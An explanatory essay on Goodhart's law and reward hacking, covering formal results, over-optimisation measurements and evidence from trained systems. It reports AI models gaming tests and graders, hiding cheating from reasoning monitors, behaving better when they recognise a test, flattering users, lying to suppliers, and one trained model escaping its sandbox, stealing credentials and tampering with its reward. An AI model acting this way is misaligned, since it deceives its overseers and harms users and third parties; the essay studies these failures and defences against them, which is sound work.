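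*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that two measures equally correlated with the goal in ordinary data can perform very differently under optimisation, depending on how their errors are distributed. The paper estimates how small a top fraction of candidates one can select before the measure stops being informative within that fraction. For heavy-tailed error, the paper's rule of thumb is to go no further than the top 14% when the correlation is 0.99, and about the top half when it is 0.9. For normal error, the corresponding approximation at a correlation of 0.99 allows selection down to roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

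*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection on the measure grows ever stronger.

| Outcome | Effect of ever harder selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed true value, light-tailed error |
| Benign | The measure's correlation with the goal fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normal value and normal error |
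| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum | Normal value and independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | The goal approaches its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is larger when the true value is smaller |

Both columns of the worked example fit this scheme: normal error is benign and heavy-tailed error is weak. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case in which the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so the heavy-tailed column would count as strong for them.)

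The worst outcome in the table occurs only when the error depends on the true value. Suppose the heart-rate sensor makes its largest errors on users with poor circulation, and always makes them look healthier than they are. The highest scores would then belong mostly to the least healthy users. In the case Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse, a lighter tail on the error makes the goal fall faster, because an error of a given extreme size then requires a lower true value. This is the opposite of what happens when error and value are independent.

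The first two rows of the table matter as much as the last two. If a few routines are many times better than the rest and the measurement errors are modest, the developer should search as widely as possible and trust the score. Even if the proxy overstates how good the best routines are, it may still rank them correctly.

### Whether a proxy can be safe to optimise

A developer might hope for a guarantee that improving the proxy never makes the real outcome worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this guarantee. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the measure in a way that does not serve the intended goal. A proxy is *hackable* with respect to a true reward if, for some pair of policies, one scores strictly higher on the proxy and the other scores strictly higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*.

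Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room either completely or not at all. Any set of rooms that scores higher on this proxy includes at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so adding the kitchen to the lower-scoring set can at most make the two sets equally valuable to the owner.

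The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which gives it a proxy score and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times out of ten, which gives it a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment of the standard kind, if the system may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The argument is short for policies that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then stick to the result. Suppose the proxy is unhackable, meaning that it never strictly disagrees with the true reward about which of two policies is better, and that neither reward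 is constant. The two rewards then share a best policy and a worst one, and tossing a coin between these can produce any score in between. The true reward rates any other policy level with some mixture of the two, say 60% best and 40% worst. If the proxy rated that policy level with a different mixture, say 70% best, then a mixture with 65% would rank above the policy under the true reward and below it under the proxy. This contradicts the assumption, so both rewards must match each policy to the same mixture and therefore rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies without memory, and show that considering only near-best policies does not avoid it.

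For a finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since one badly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never encounter it. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward misranks a policy that solves climate change but neglects the dishes, though there is no need to worry that the robot will find that policy. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking but doesn't establish how often proxies fail in practice.

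### Why more training can undo earlier gains

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why a proxy often helps at first and harms later. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in the direction that most quickly raises the reward it is trained on. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

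The fitness assistant gives a two-dimensional version. The user has six hours a week. A strength session takes two hours, a walk takes one, and each earns one point on the proxy. Suppose that only strength sessions help this user. Starting from nothing, the assistant adds both kinds equally until the user has two of each, which fills the six hours. So far the proxy has worked well. The assistant can now raise the score only by replacing a strength session with two walks. Doing this twice raises the score from 4 to 6 and cuts the number of useful sessions from two to none.

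While the policy is inside the feasible region, optimising any proxy within 90 degrees of the true reward also increases the true reward. When the policy reaches a boundary, it has to move along it, which may reduce the true reward. This is less likely when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is smaller.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the effect is by generating many small simulated worlds with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, which gave 30,400 cases. In 19.3% of them, the true reward rose and then fell as they increased the *optimisation pressure* (how hard training pushes the policy towards higher scores). The worlds were small and the rewards artificial, so the percentage is weak evidence about commercial systems, but it shows that the drop is neither inevitable nor rare.

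Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop training. The developer supplies an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training ends when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the example the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1. The gain is about 1.41 until the hours run out and about 0.45 afterwards, so training stops at two sessions of each kind. They prove that, under mild conditions, this rule gives the best worst-case result, and in their experiments it prevented every drop in true reward.

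The rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment. In the example, this loss would occur if walks were just as good for this user as strength sessions. Six walks would then be the best week, but the assistant would stop at four sessions to avoid a problem that did not exist. The protection can also fail completely if the true angle is larger than the limit the developer supplies.

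### Over-optimisation measured

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how optimising language models against a proxy first raises and then lowers their score on the true objective. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold score.

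They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, draws $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

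$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the proxy's flaws reduce the gains. On the best-of-$n$ curve, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. On the reinforcement learning curve, it falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000.

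Larger reward models and more training data raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more, which surprised the researchers.

In the worked example with normal error, true value can only rise with the proxy score. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that their proxies had a worse problem than normally distributed noise, either errors with a different distribution or a different Goodhart effect.

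Gao and colleagues' experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, and their constants do not apply to current systems. The experiments also treated one reward model's scores, the gold scores, as the truth, so they did not address what people want. Later theory has most changed the understanding of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is proportional to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score for a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so it worked much like stopping early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues (2024), whose work Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise, proved a stronger result: if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy score, a small penalty and little true value.

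With the heavy-tailed error from the table, about one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If a policy starts giving such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by more than 1 while its average true value hardly changes. Its divergence from the original policy is about 0.013, less than a tenth of the divergence that comes from picking the better of two drafts. With normal error, the top billionth of answers have errors of only about 6, so the same change would raise the average score by about 0.006.

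### Whether anyone can know where the breaking point is

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a gap between measure and goal is unavoidable, and that nobody can predict when it will start to do harm. They give two reasons for the gap. First, training never finds the best policy for its own objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search stops before it is complete. Second, the objective cannot fully capture what people want, because training needs an explicit function, while people's preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many cases undecided.

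This argument rests on general conditions and is not a theorem, but it is hard to dispute for a request like "improve my fitness". Maier and colleagues' next step is more contestable. They reason that nobody can find out how heavy the tails of the error are, because nobody can write down the true goal. They consider the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems, because the error can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They fear that without one, autonomous systems would come to resist correction, since a system that people can restrain reaches fewer high-scoring outcomes.

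The formal results behind this cover particular families of distributions, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring tails in real applications to future work. People can sometimes observe whether a goal has been met even if nobody has written it down. For example, a doctor can examine the user after three months without a formula for fitness, and Karwowski and colleagues note that such expensive expert judgements could be used to estimate the angle between proxy and goal. The claim that the breaking point is unknowable is strongest for goals that nobody can check even at great expense.

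### Remedies and their limits

Early stopping needs some independent check on the proxy. A developer who can occasionally assess true performance reliably can stop when it starts to fall, as Gao and colleagues could with their gold standard. Without such assessments, the developer has to guess the angle between the proxy and the true objective, and a cautious guess loses much of the improvement that optimising the proxy could have delivered.

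Another approach is to stop maximising the proxy. Skalse and colleagues mention the *quantiliser*, a 2016 design that picks at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of what a trusted policy would do. No behaviour can then become more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, so a dangerous action that policy would take once in 10,000 times is taken at most once in 1,000. This limit holds however misleading the proxy is, whereas the KL penalty gives no such guarantee. However, the quantiliser is only as good as the trusted policy, and it excludes any excellent plan that policy would never have produced. The protection also weakens over a long run of decisions, because when a harm takes several unusual steps in a row, each step can become ten times as likely.

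Using several measures helps to the extent that their errors are independent. With four measures, each with its own standard normal error, the expected true value is 80% of the average score, compared with half for a single measure. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining proxies might make them more robust. But steps, sleep and heart rate all come from the same wristband, and if it is loose, all three are wrong. A measure that the developer keeps out of training can also expose an inflated score. In the normal example, a routine that scored 4 on the first measure would score about 2, on average, on a second measure with independent error. This stops working once the developer uses the second measure to choose between versions of the assistant, because it then becomes a target too.

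A developer can also reward a range. The assistant might earn the full reward for any count between 7,000 and 12,000 steps and nothing extra above that, which keeps the user within the conditions where steps correlated with health. This addresses the extremal failure but not the causal one, since beta blockers can bring a heart rate into a range as easily as below a threshold. It also doesn't remove all pressure, because an assistant that maximises the chance of the user's step count staying within the range may still nag the user about every missed walk.

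Karwowski and colleagues also suggest treating the stopping point as a signal to learn more about the goal. Once the user's six hours are full, the formula does not show whether replacing a strength session with two walks is an improvement. Until then the answer made no difference, but now the developer could ask the user that one question, revise the formula and continue training. The proxy would no longer be fixed, and feedback would change it only when the answer matters. The user's answer is also a measurement, though, and a tired user who prefers walks may give the wrong one.

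## Evidence that trained systems exploit their measures

Evidence from real systems is needed to learn how often they exploit the gap between a measure and a goal, and how much harm results, because simulated worlds and invented distributions cannot show either. Developers and outside researchers have published such evidence on systems that optimise automatic checks, human approval and engagement. There is more evidence on automatic checks than on the other two, because it is easier to prove that a program cheated on a test than that a chatbot was too agreeable.

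### Automatic checks

In 2016 OpenAI trained programs to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect racing skill and put the game into an internal benchmark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the trained program found an isolated lagoon where it could steer the boat in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

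The assumption was reasonable for people, who hit the targets in the course of racing. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, and anyone watching would have seen that the boat was not racing.

The boat reached the lagoon by trial and error and had no concept of a race. Language models have read about software tests and how people get round them, so they can work out where a loophole might be. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, looked for such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model and published its findings in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On a set of AI research tasks with open-ended scores, the evaluators first picked out runs with abnormally high scores. They found cheating in three families of tasks, then examined every run in those families and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had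 failed and left the score low. Evaluators who check only suspiciously good results will therefore undercount attempts to cheat. Another set of tasks had mostly pass-or-fail scores, which cannot look abnormal, so METR had a second model flag suspicious runs. Both methods raise many false alarms.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead models to misbehave in other settings. They told models about certain loopholes, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents that described the loopholes, and then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the loopholes worked. Models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in tests unrelated to the coding tasks. Training on the documents alone did not have this effect, which suggests that the learned cheating caused it.

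Outsiders could not check this directly, because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using four models that anyone can download and a set of programming problems with three loopholes. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and putting the reasoning in the required format earned 1. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings. When the models instead learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 invented documents, two learned to cheat and two did not.

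Misbehaviour beyond cheating was less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged each model's results over six tests, and the worst model in the documents-only version misbehaved 12.8% of the time. Most of that came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65% of the time. A comparison model, trained the same way but with the loopholes closed, also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. For two of the four models, the documents alone raised the average before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's result. The replication supports the claim that models readily learn to cheat, but gives weaker support to the claim that cheating leads to wider misbehaviour.

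The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to learn to cheat by reinforcement learning was harder than expected. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry the habit from one problem to another.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment closer to commercial practice. Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of the company's Opus line on 80 of its production environments that they knew to be hackable. They regard the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, as a plausible stand-in for what a real training run might have produced if Anthropic had not worked to prevent and detect such cheating.

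In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus escaped its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it went ahead after describing the target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

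OpenAI calls a model *reward-seeking* if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Hacker-Opus fits this definition, since its written reasoning during these episodes showed a strong desire for a high score. It was also willing to tamper with the reward function, which nearly meets Turner's stricter test for pursuing reward. The arithmetic of training does not determine whether a model will come to pursue reward, but this behaviour settles the question for Hacker-Opus.

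The model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader and no misbehaviour that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. The simulated attacks were modelled on real events. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, to get the solution to a benchmark. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to such incidents. Their comparison shows that it caused the attacks by their own model, but this is weaker evidence about other developers' models.

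A model scored on how much money it makes can also exploit the measure by mistreating customers and suppliers. The start-up Andon Labs ranks models by the final bank balance of a simulated vending-machine company that they manage. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third in October 2026. According to a Russian news report, *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), it achieved this partly by fabricating confirmation emails, lying to suppliers and refusing refunds for faulty goods. In one published piece of its reasoning, it decided to ignore a customer's claim because paying would lower the balance and therefore the score. A real shopkeeper who did this would lose customers and perhaps face a lawsuit, but the final bank balance in the simulation reflected neither consequence.

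These studies used different models and opportunities to cheat, so their rates are hard to compare. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan tested many current models on the same 25 scenarios. The lowest rates below come from TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and the highest from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
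|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions.

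Gray Swan wants rates very close to 0% because agents meet loopholes many times a day. If an agent came across 50 loopholes in a day's work and the benchmark's rates carried over, the chance that it would exploit at least one would be about 33% at a rate of 0.8% and about 88% at 4.1%. The rates may well not carry over, since they depend heavily on the test. The earlier *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates of only 0% to 13.9%.

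### Human approval

People's ratings can fail in the same way, though the failure is harder to see. *Sycophancy* is the habit of pleasing or agreeing with users even when they are wrong or about to do something unwise. OpenAI later wrote that the GPT-4o update it released in April 2025 not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

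The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the weighted mix of signals that makes up ChatGPT's reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks the fitness assistant whether to run on a strained calf. The primary signal scores a frank "no" at 0.8 and an encouraging "go for it" at 0.5. Users' ratings score the frank answer at 0.5 and the encouraging one at 0.9.

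| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Encouraging answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The ranking flips at a weight of about 43%. Well before that, the gap between the answers narrows, so training works less strongly against encouragement, and another small change may be enough to make the model favor it. OpenAI's April update contained several such changes, including to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but testing them one at a time could not reveal an effect that appeared only when they were combined.

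OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations (automated tests on fixed sets of questions), hands-on sessions with expert testers, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The offline evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the model, so those results looked good too.

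That second result, from the A/B test, was weaker evidence than it seemed. The test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just added the thumbs ratings to the reward. A second measure exposes an inflated score only if its errors are independent of the first measure's, and here both would have favoured an agreeable answer for the same reason.

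Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead of the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's Model Spec, the written rules for how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. In Juggins's terms, the specification was sound, but the encoding left part of it out.

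The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full return to the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later it announced changes to its release process:

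- It would add tests for sycophancy to the checks before each release.
- Problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, could block a release even when the A/B results looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some users could volunteer to try models early.

The second of these matters most because it lets unquantified judgement overrule the numbers. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy for the user's good, though a better one than a thumbs-up, since a user who injures a calf on bad advice may stop being grateful.

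Sycophancy persisted after the update. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that sycophancy also occurred regularly in Anthropic's models, which sometimes confirmed users' delusions. OpenAI said its newly released GPT-5 was substantially less sycophantic. Such comparisons by companies need care. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for that model, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the report switches between two older models as the baseline so that Argon always wins, most clearly on sycophancy.

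### Engagement

Social media companies measure what people do with posts instead of asking them for ratings. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, repost or linger on a post for at least two minutes. In Twitter's own experiments, this ranking succeeded by the company's measure, since people spent more time on the service than they did with a simple list of the newest posts.

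*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Twitter users wanted what they engaged with. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, without displaying them. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Each participant then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from users' own choices of whom to follow. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

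The table shows, in standard deviations, the differences between Twitter's selection and the newest posts. The standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary. A difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

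The posts Twitter selected were also more partisan and more hostile to readers' political opponents, by 0.24 each, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

Twitter's algorithm did what it was built to do, and across all posts users very slightly preferred its choices. Among political posts, however, it favoured angry ones, and users said they would rather see something else. A user may reply to an angry post while wishing it had not appeared, and that reply still counts as a success when the ranking uses predicted replies.

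Milli and colleagues then built an alternative timeline for each user by scoring each of roughly 20 posts as 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if not and 0 if indifferent, and keeping the ten with the highest scores. This timeline was less angry, happier and less partisan than Twitter's, but the improvement came almost entirely from dropping posts by readers' political opponents and posts hostile to readers' own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. What users say they want is also a proxy, and ranking by it may produce a timeline that confirms what they already believe. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see extra posts from their own side.

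The study was a snapshot, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The alternative timeline was drawn from only 20 posts, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not capture a slower process in which ranking changes whom people follow and what they write.

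### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch cheating. This works only while the written reasoning accurately reflects what the model is doing. If training rewards or punishes the text itself, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well even if it is inaccurate.

If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The second option still earns the high score. Anyone monitoring the training by reading the reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases.

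Not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays honest. In experiments with open models, Golechha and colleagues saw a model work through a problem properly in its reasoning and then use a loophole in its answer. For one model this happened more often when they strengthened the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, although no part of the reward punished it for mentioning a loophole. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* similarly reports that commercial models rarely admitted cheating or flagged it in their reasoning when the UK AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks. The institute's monitor may have missed cases, so its rates are lower bounds.

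### How much the low rates prove

A reward hacking rate of 0.8% might mean that developers are learning to specify what they want and that the problem is becoming minor. It might also mean that testers detect only the kinds of exploits they already know about.

Gray Swan found that, in the same scenarios, one developer's model cheated 0.8% of the time and another's 62.8%, so what developers do in training evidently makes a large difference. Greater ability doesn't seem to make cheating inevitable. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the evidence on how capability affects cheating as mixed, although more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

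However, better specification is only one way to get such a result. Gray Swan's scenarios give a model a chance to cheat, and the model does well if it doesn't. Its developer may have closed the loopholes in its training environments, which is better specification, or may have penalised the cheating that the developer's monitors recognised. Or the developer may have used *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking the shortcut does not teach it to disobey. Qi and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting because they expect some reward hacking to slip through. They find reward hacking very hard to eliminate in large training runs and expect this to get harder as models improve. A company could have a low rate of cheating on the benchmark while its own reward functions remained full of gaps.

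Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of the situations an agent will meet. If they were drawn at random from all such situations, a model that always cheated in 11% of situations and never in the rest would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score. Running each scenario hundreds of times would not help, because it would not test any new situations.

A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), records more signs of such recognition in this model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model, which has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz also quotes Gemini 4 Argon deciding against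 a hijack because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". That reason would not apply where the model expected no researchers to be looking. One of the makers of Hacker-Opus likewise comments that ordinary behavioural tests give very little sign that anything is wrong with it.

Tests can also catch exploits that nobody anticipated. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly, so any model that passes must have cheated, whatever its method. According to NIST, the US standards agency, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The UK institute accidentally created a similar test when it misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation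 systems.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three ways of detecting cheating in programming tasks and checked the results against human review. Language models acting as judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and extra tests hidden from the programmer added very little.

The evidence supports limited optimism. The best developers have made recognisable cheating on automatic checks rare, at least when a model may suspect it is being tested, but nobody has shown that the same models behave as well in situations unlike those in the benchmarks. Gray Swan or another evaluator could test this by running the leading models on impossible tasks and secret scenarios. Secrecy would matter because a public ranking gives developers a reason to train for published scenarios.

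Measures of approval and engagement have no equivalent of the impossible task. A thumbs-up from a flattered user looks the same in the data as one from a user the answer helped, and an angry reply counts as much as an interested one. Researchers came to suspect Twitter's ranking only when they asked users a question that the company's measure left out, and OpenAI's best warning came from testers who could say only that the model felt wrong.

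## Learning the objective from human feedback

A developer who expects the fitness formula to be wrong somewhere can use the user's complaints in two ways. The assistant can treat the goal as fixed but unknown, and use both the formula and the complaints as evidence about it. Or the complaints can change the formula, and with it the objective. Researchers have developed both approaches in some detail, and they fail in different situations.

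### Reading the formula as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and three colleagues, builds a method on this fact. The system assumes that the designer chose a formula that works well in the environment the designer was thinking about, and infers from this choice what the designer probably wants:

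$$P(\tilde r\mid r^{*},M)\ \propto\ \exp\bigl(\beta\,V(\pi_{\tilde r};\,r^{*},M)\bigr)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the written reward, $r^{*}$ is the true one, and $M$ is the environment the designer had in mind. $V$ is the value, under $r^{*}$, of the policy trained on $\tilde r$ in $M$, and $\beta$ measures how carefully the designer chooses. Given the written reward, Bayes' rule then assigns a probability to each possible true reward.

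Suppose the developer tested the assistant only on healthy office workers and wrote a formula that rewards steps. The developer may care only about steps, or may also care a great deal about avoiding injury. Nobody in the test group came close to an injury, so a formula with an injury penalty would have produced the same behaviour. The choice of formula is therefore no evidence about which goal the developer has, and if the two were equally likely beforehand, they still are. Now a runner with a strained calf signs up. A run is worth +3 under the steps-only goal and −10 under the goal that includes injury, and rest is worth 0 under both. An assistant that takes the formula literally recommends the run, while one that averages over the two goals scores the run at −3.5 and recommends rest.

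Leaving something out of a reward is informative only if the designer had a chance to notice the omission. The same formula would therefore support a different conclusion if the test group had included injured runners. Suppose the steps formula led to results in this group worth 5 to a developer who cares only about steps and −2 to one who minds injuries, while a formula with an injury penalty led to results worth 4 and 3, respectively. With $\beta=1$, the first kind of developer writes the steps formula 73% of the time and the second kind 0.7% of the time. The assistant can then be 99% sure that injuries do not matter to this developer, and it recommends the run.

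Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot whose designer had planned for grass and dirt but never thought of lava. The robot planned cautiously across the rewards that were still plausible and avoided the lava. The method requires a set of candidate rewards that includes the right one, and information about which situations the designer considered.

### Assistance games

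A written formula is only one piece of evidence about what a user wants, and the user's behaviour keeps providing more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell observes that AI researchers stopped assuming in the 1980s that a machine could be certain of the state of the world, but mostly kept assuming that it could be certain of its objective. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise people's preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

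An *assistance game* makes this precise. In the simplest version, a person and a robot share one payoff, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each payoff the person might have and updates these probabilities as they both act. Older methods infer preferences by having the machine watch a person who behaves as if unobserved, whereas in an assistance game the person can teach the machine. For example, a user who knows the assistant is learning might skip a session and say why, because the explanation will improve next month's advice.

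*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, examines when such a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose the assistant has planned a course of hill running. With probability 0.6 the course is worth +10 to the user, and with probability 0.4 it is worth −20 because it would bring back an old knee injury. Only the user knows about the injury. If the assistant starts the course, the expected value is $0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$. If it drops the idea, the value is 0. If it proposes the course and accepts the user's answer, the user agrees in the good case and refuses in the bad one, so the expected value is $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$.

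For any uncertain plan with value $U$, the gain from deferring to a person who knows $U$ and chooses accordingly is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\ \geq\ 0$$

The gain from letting the person decide is never negative, because the person picks the better option in each case, while the robot on its own must pick one option for all cases. The person's veto is valuable by the robot's own objective, so the robot needs no separate instruction to obey. Russell also reports that, under certain assumptions about its starting beliefs, a robot that solves an assistance game never leaves the person worse off, and that such robots tend to leave alone whatever they do not know the value of.

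### When deference runs out

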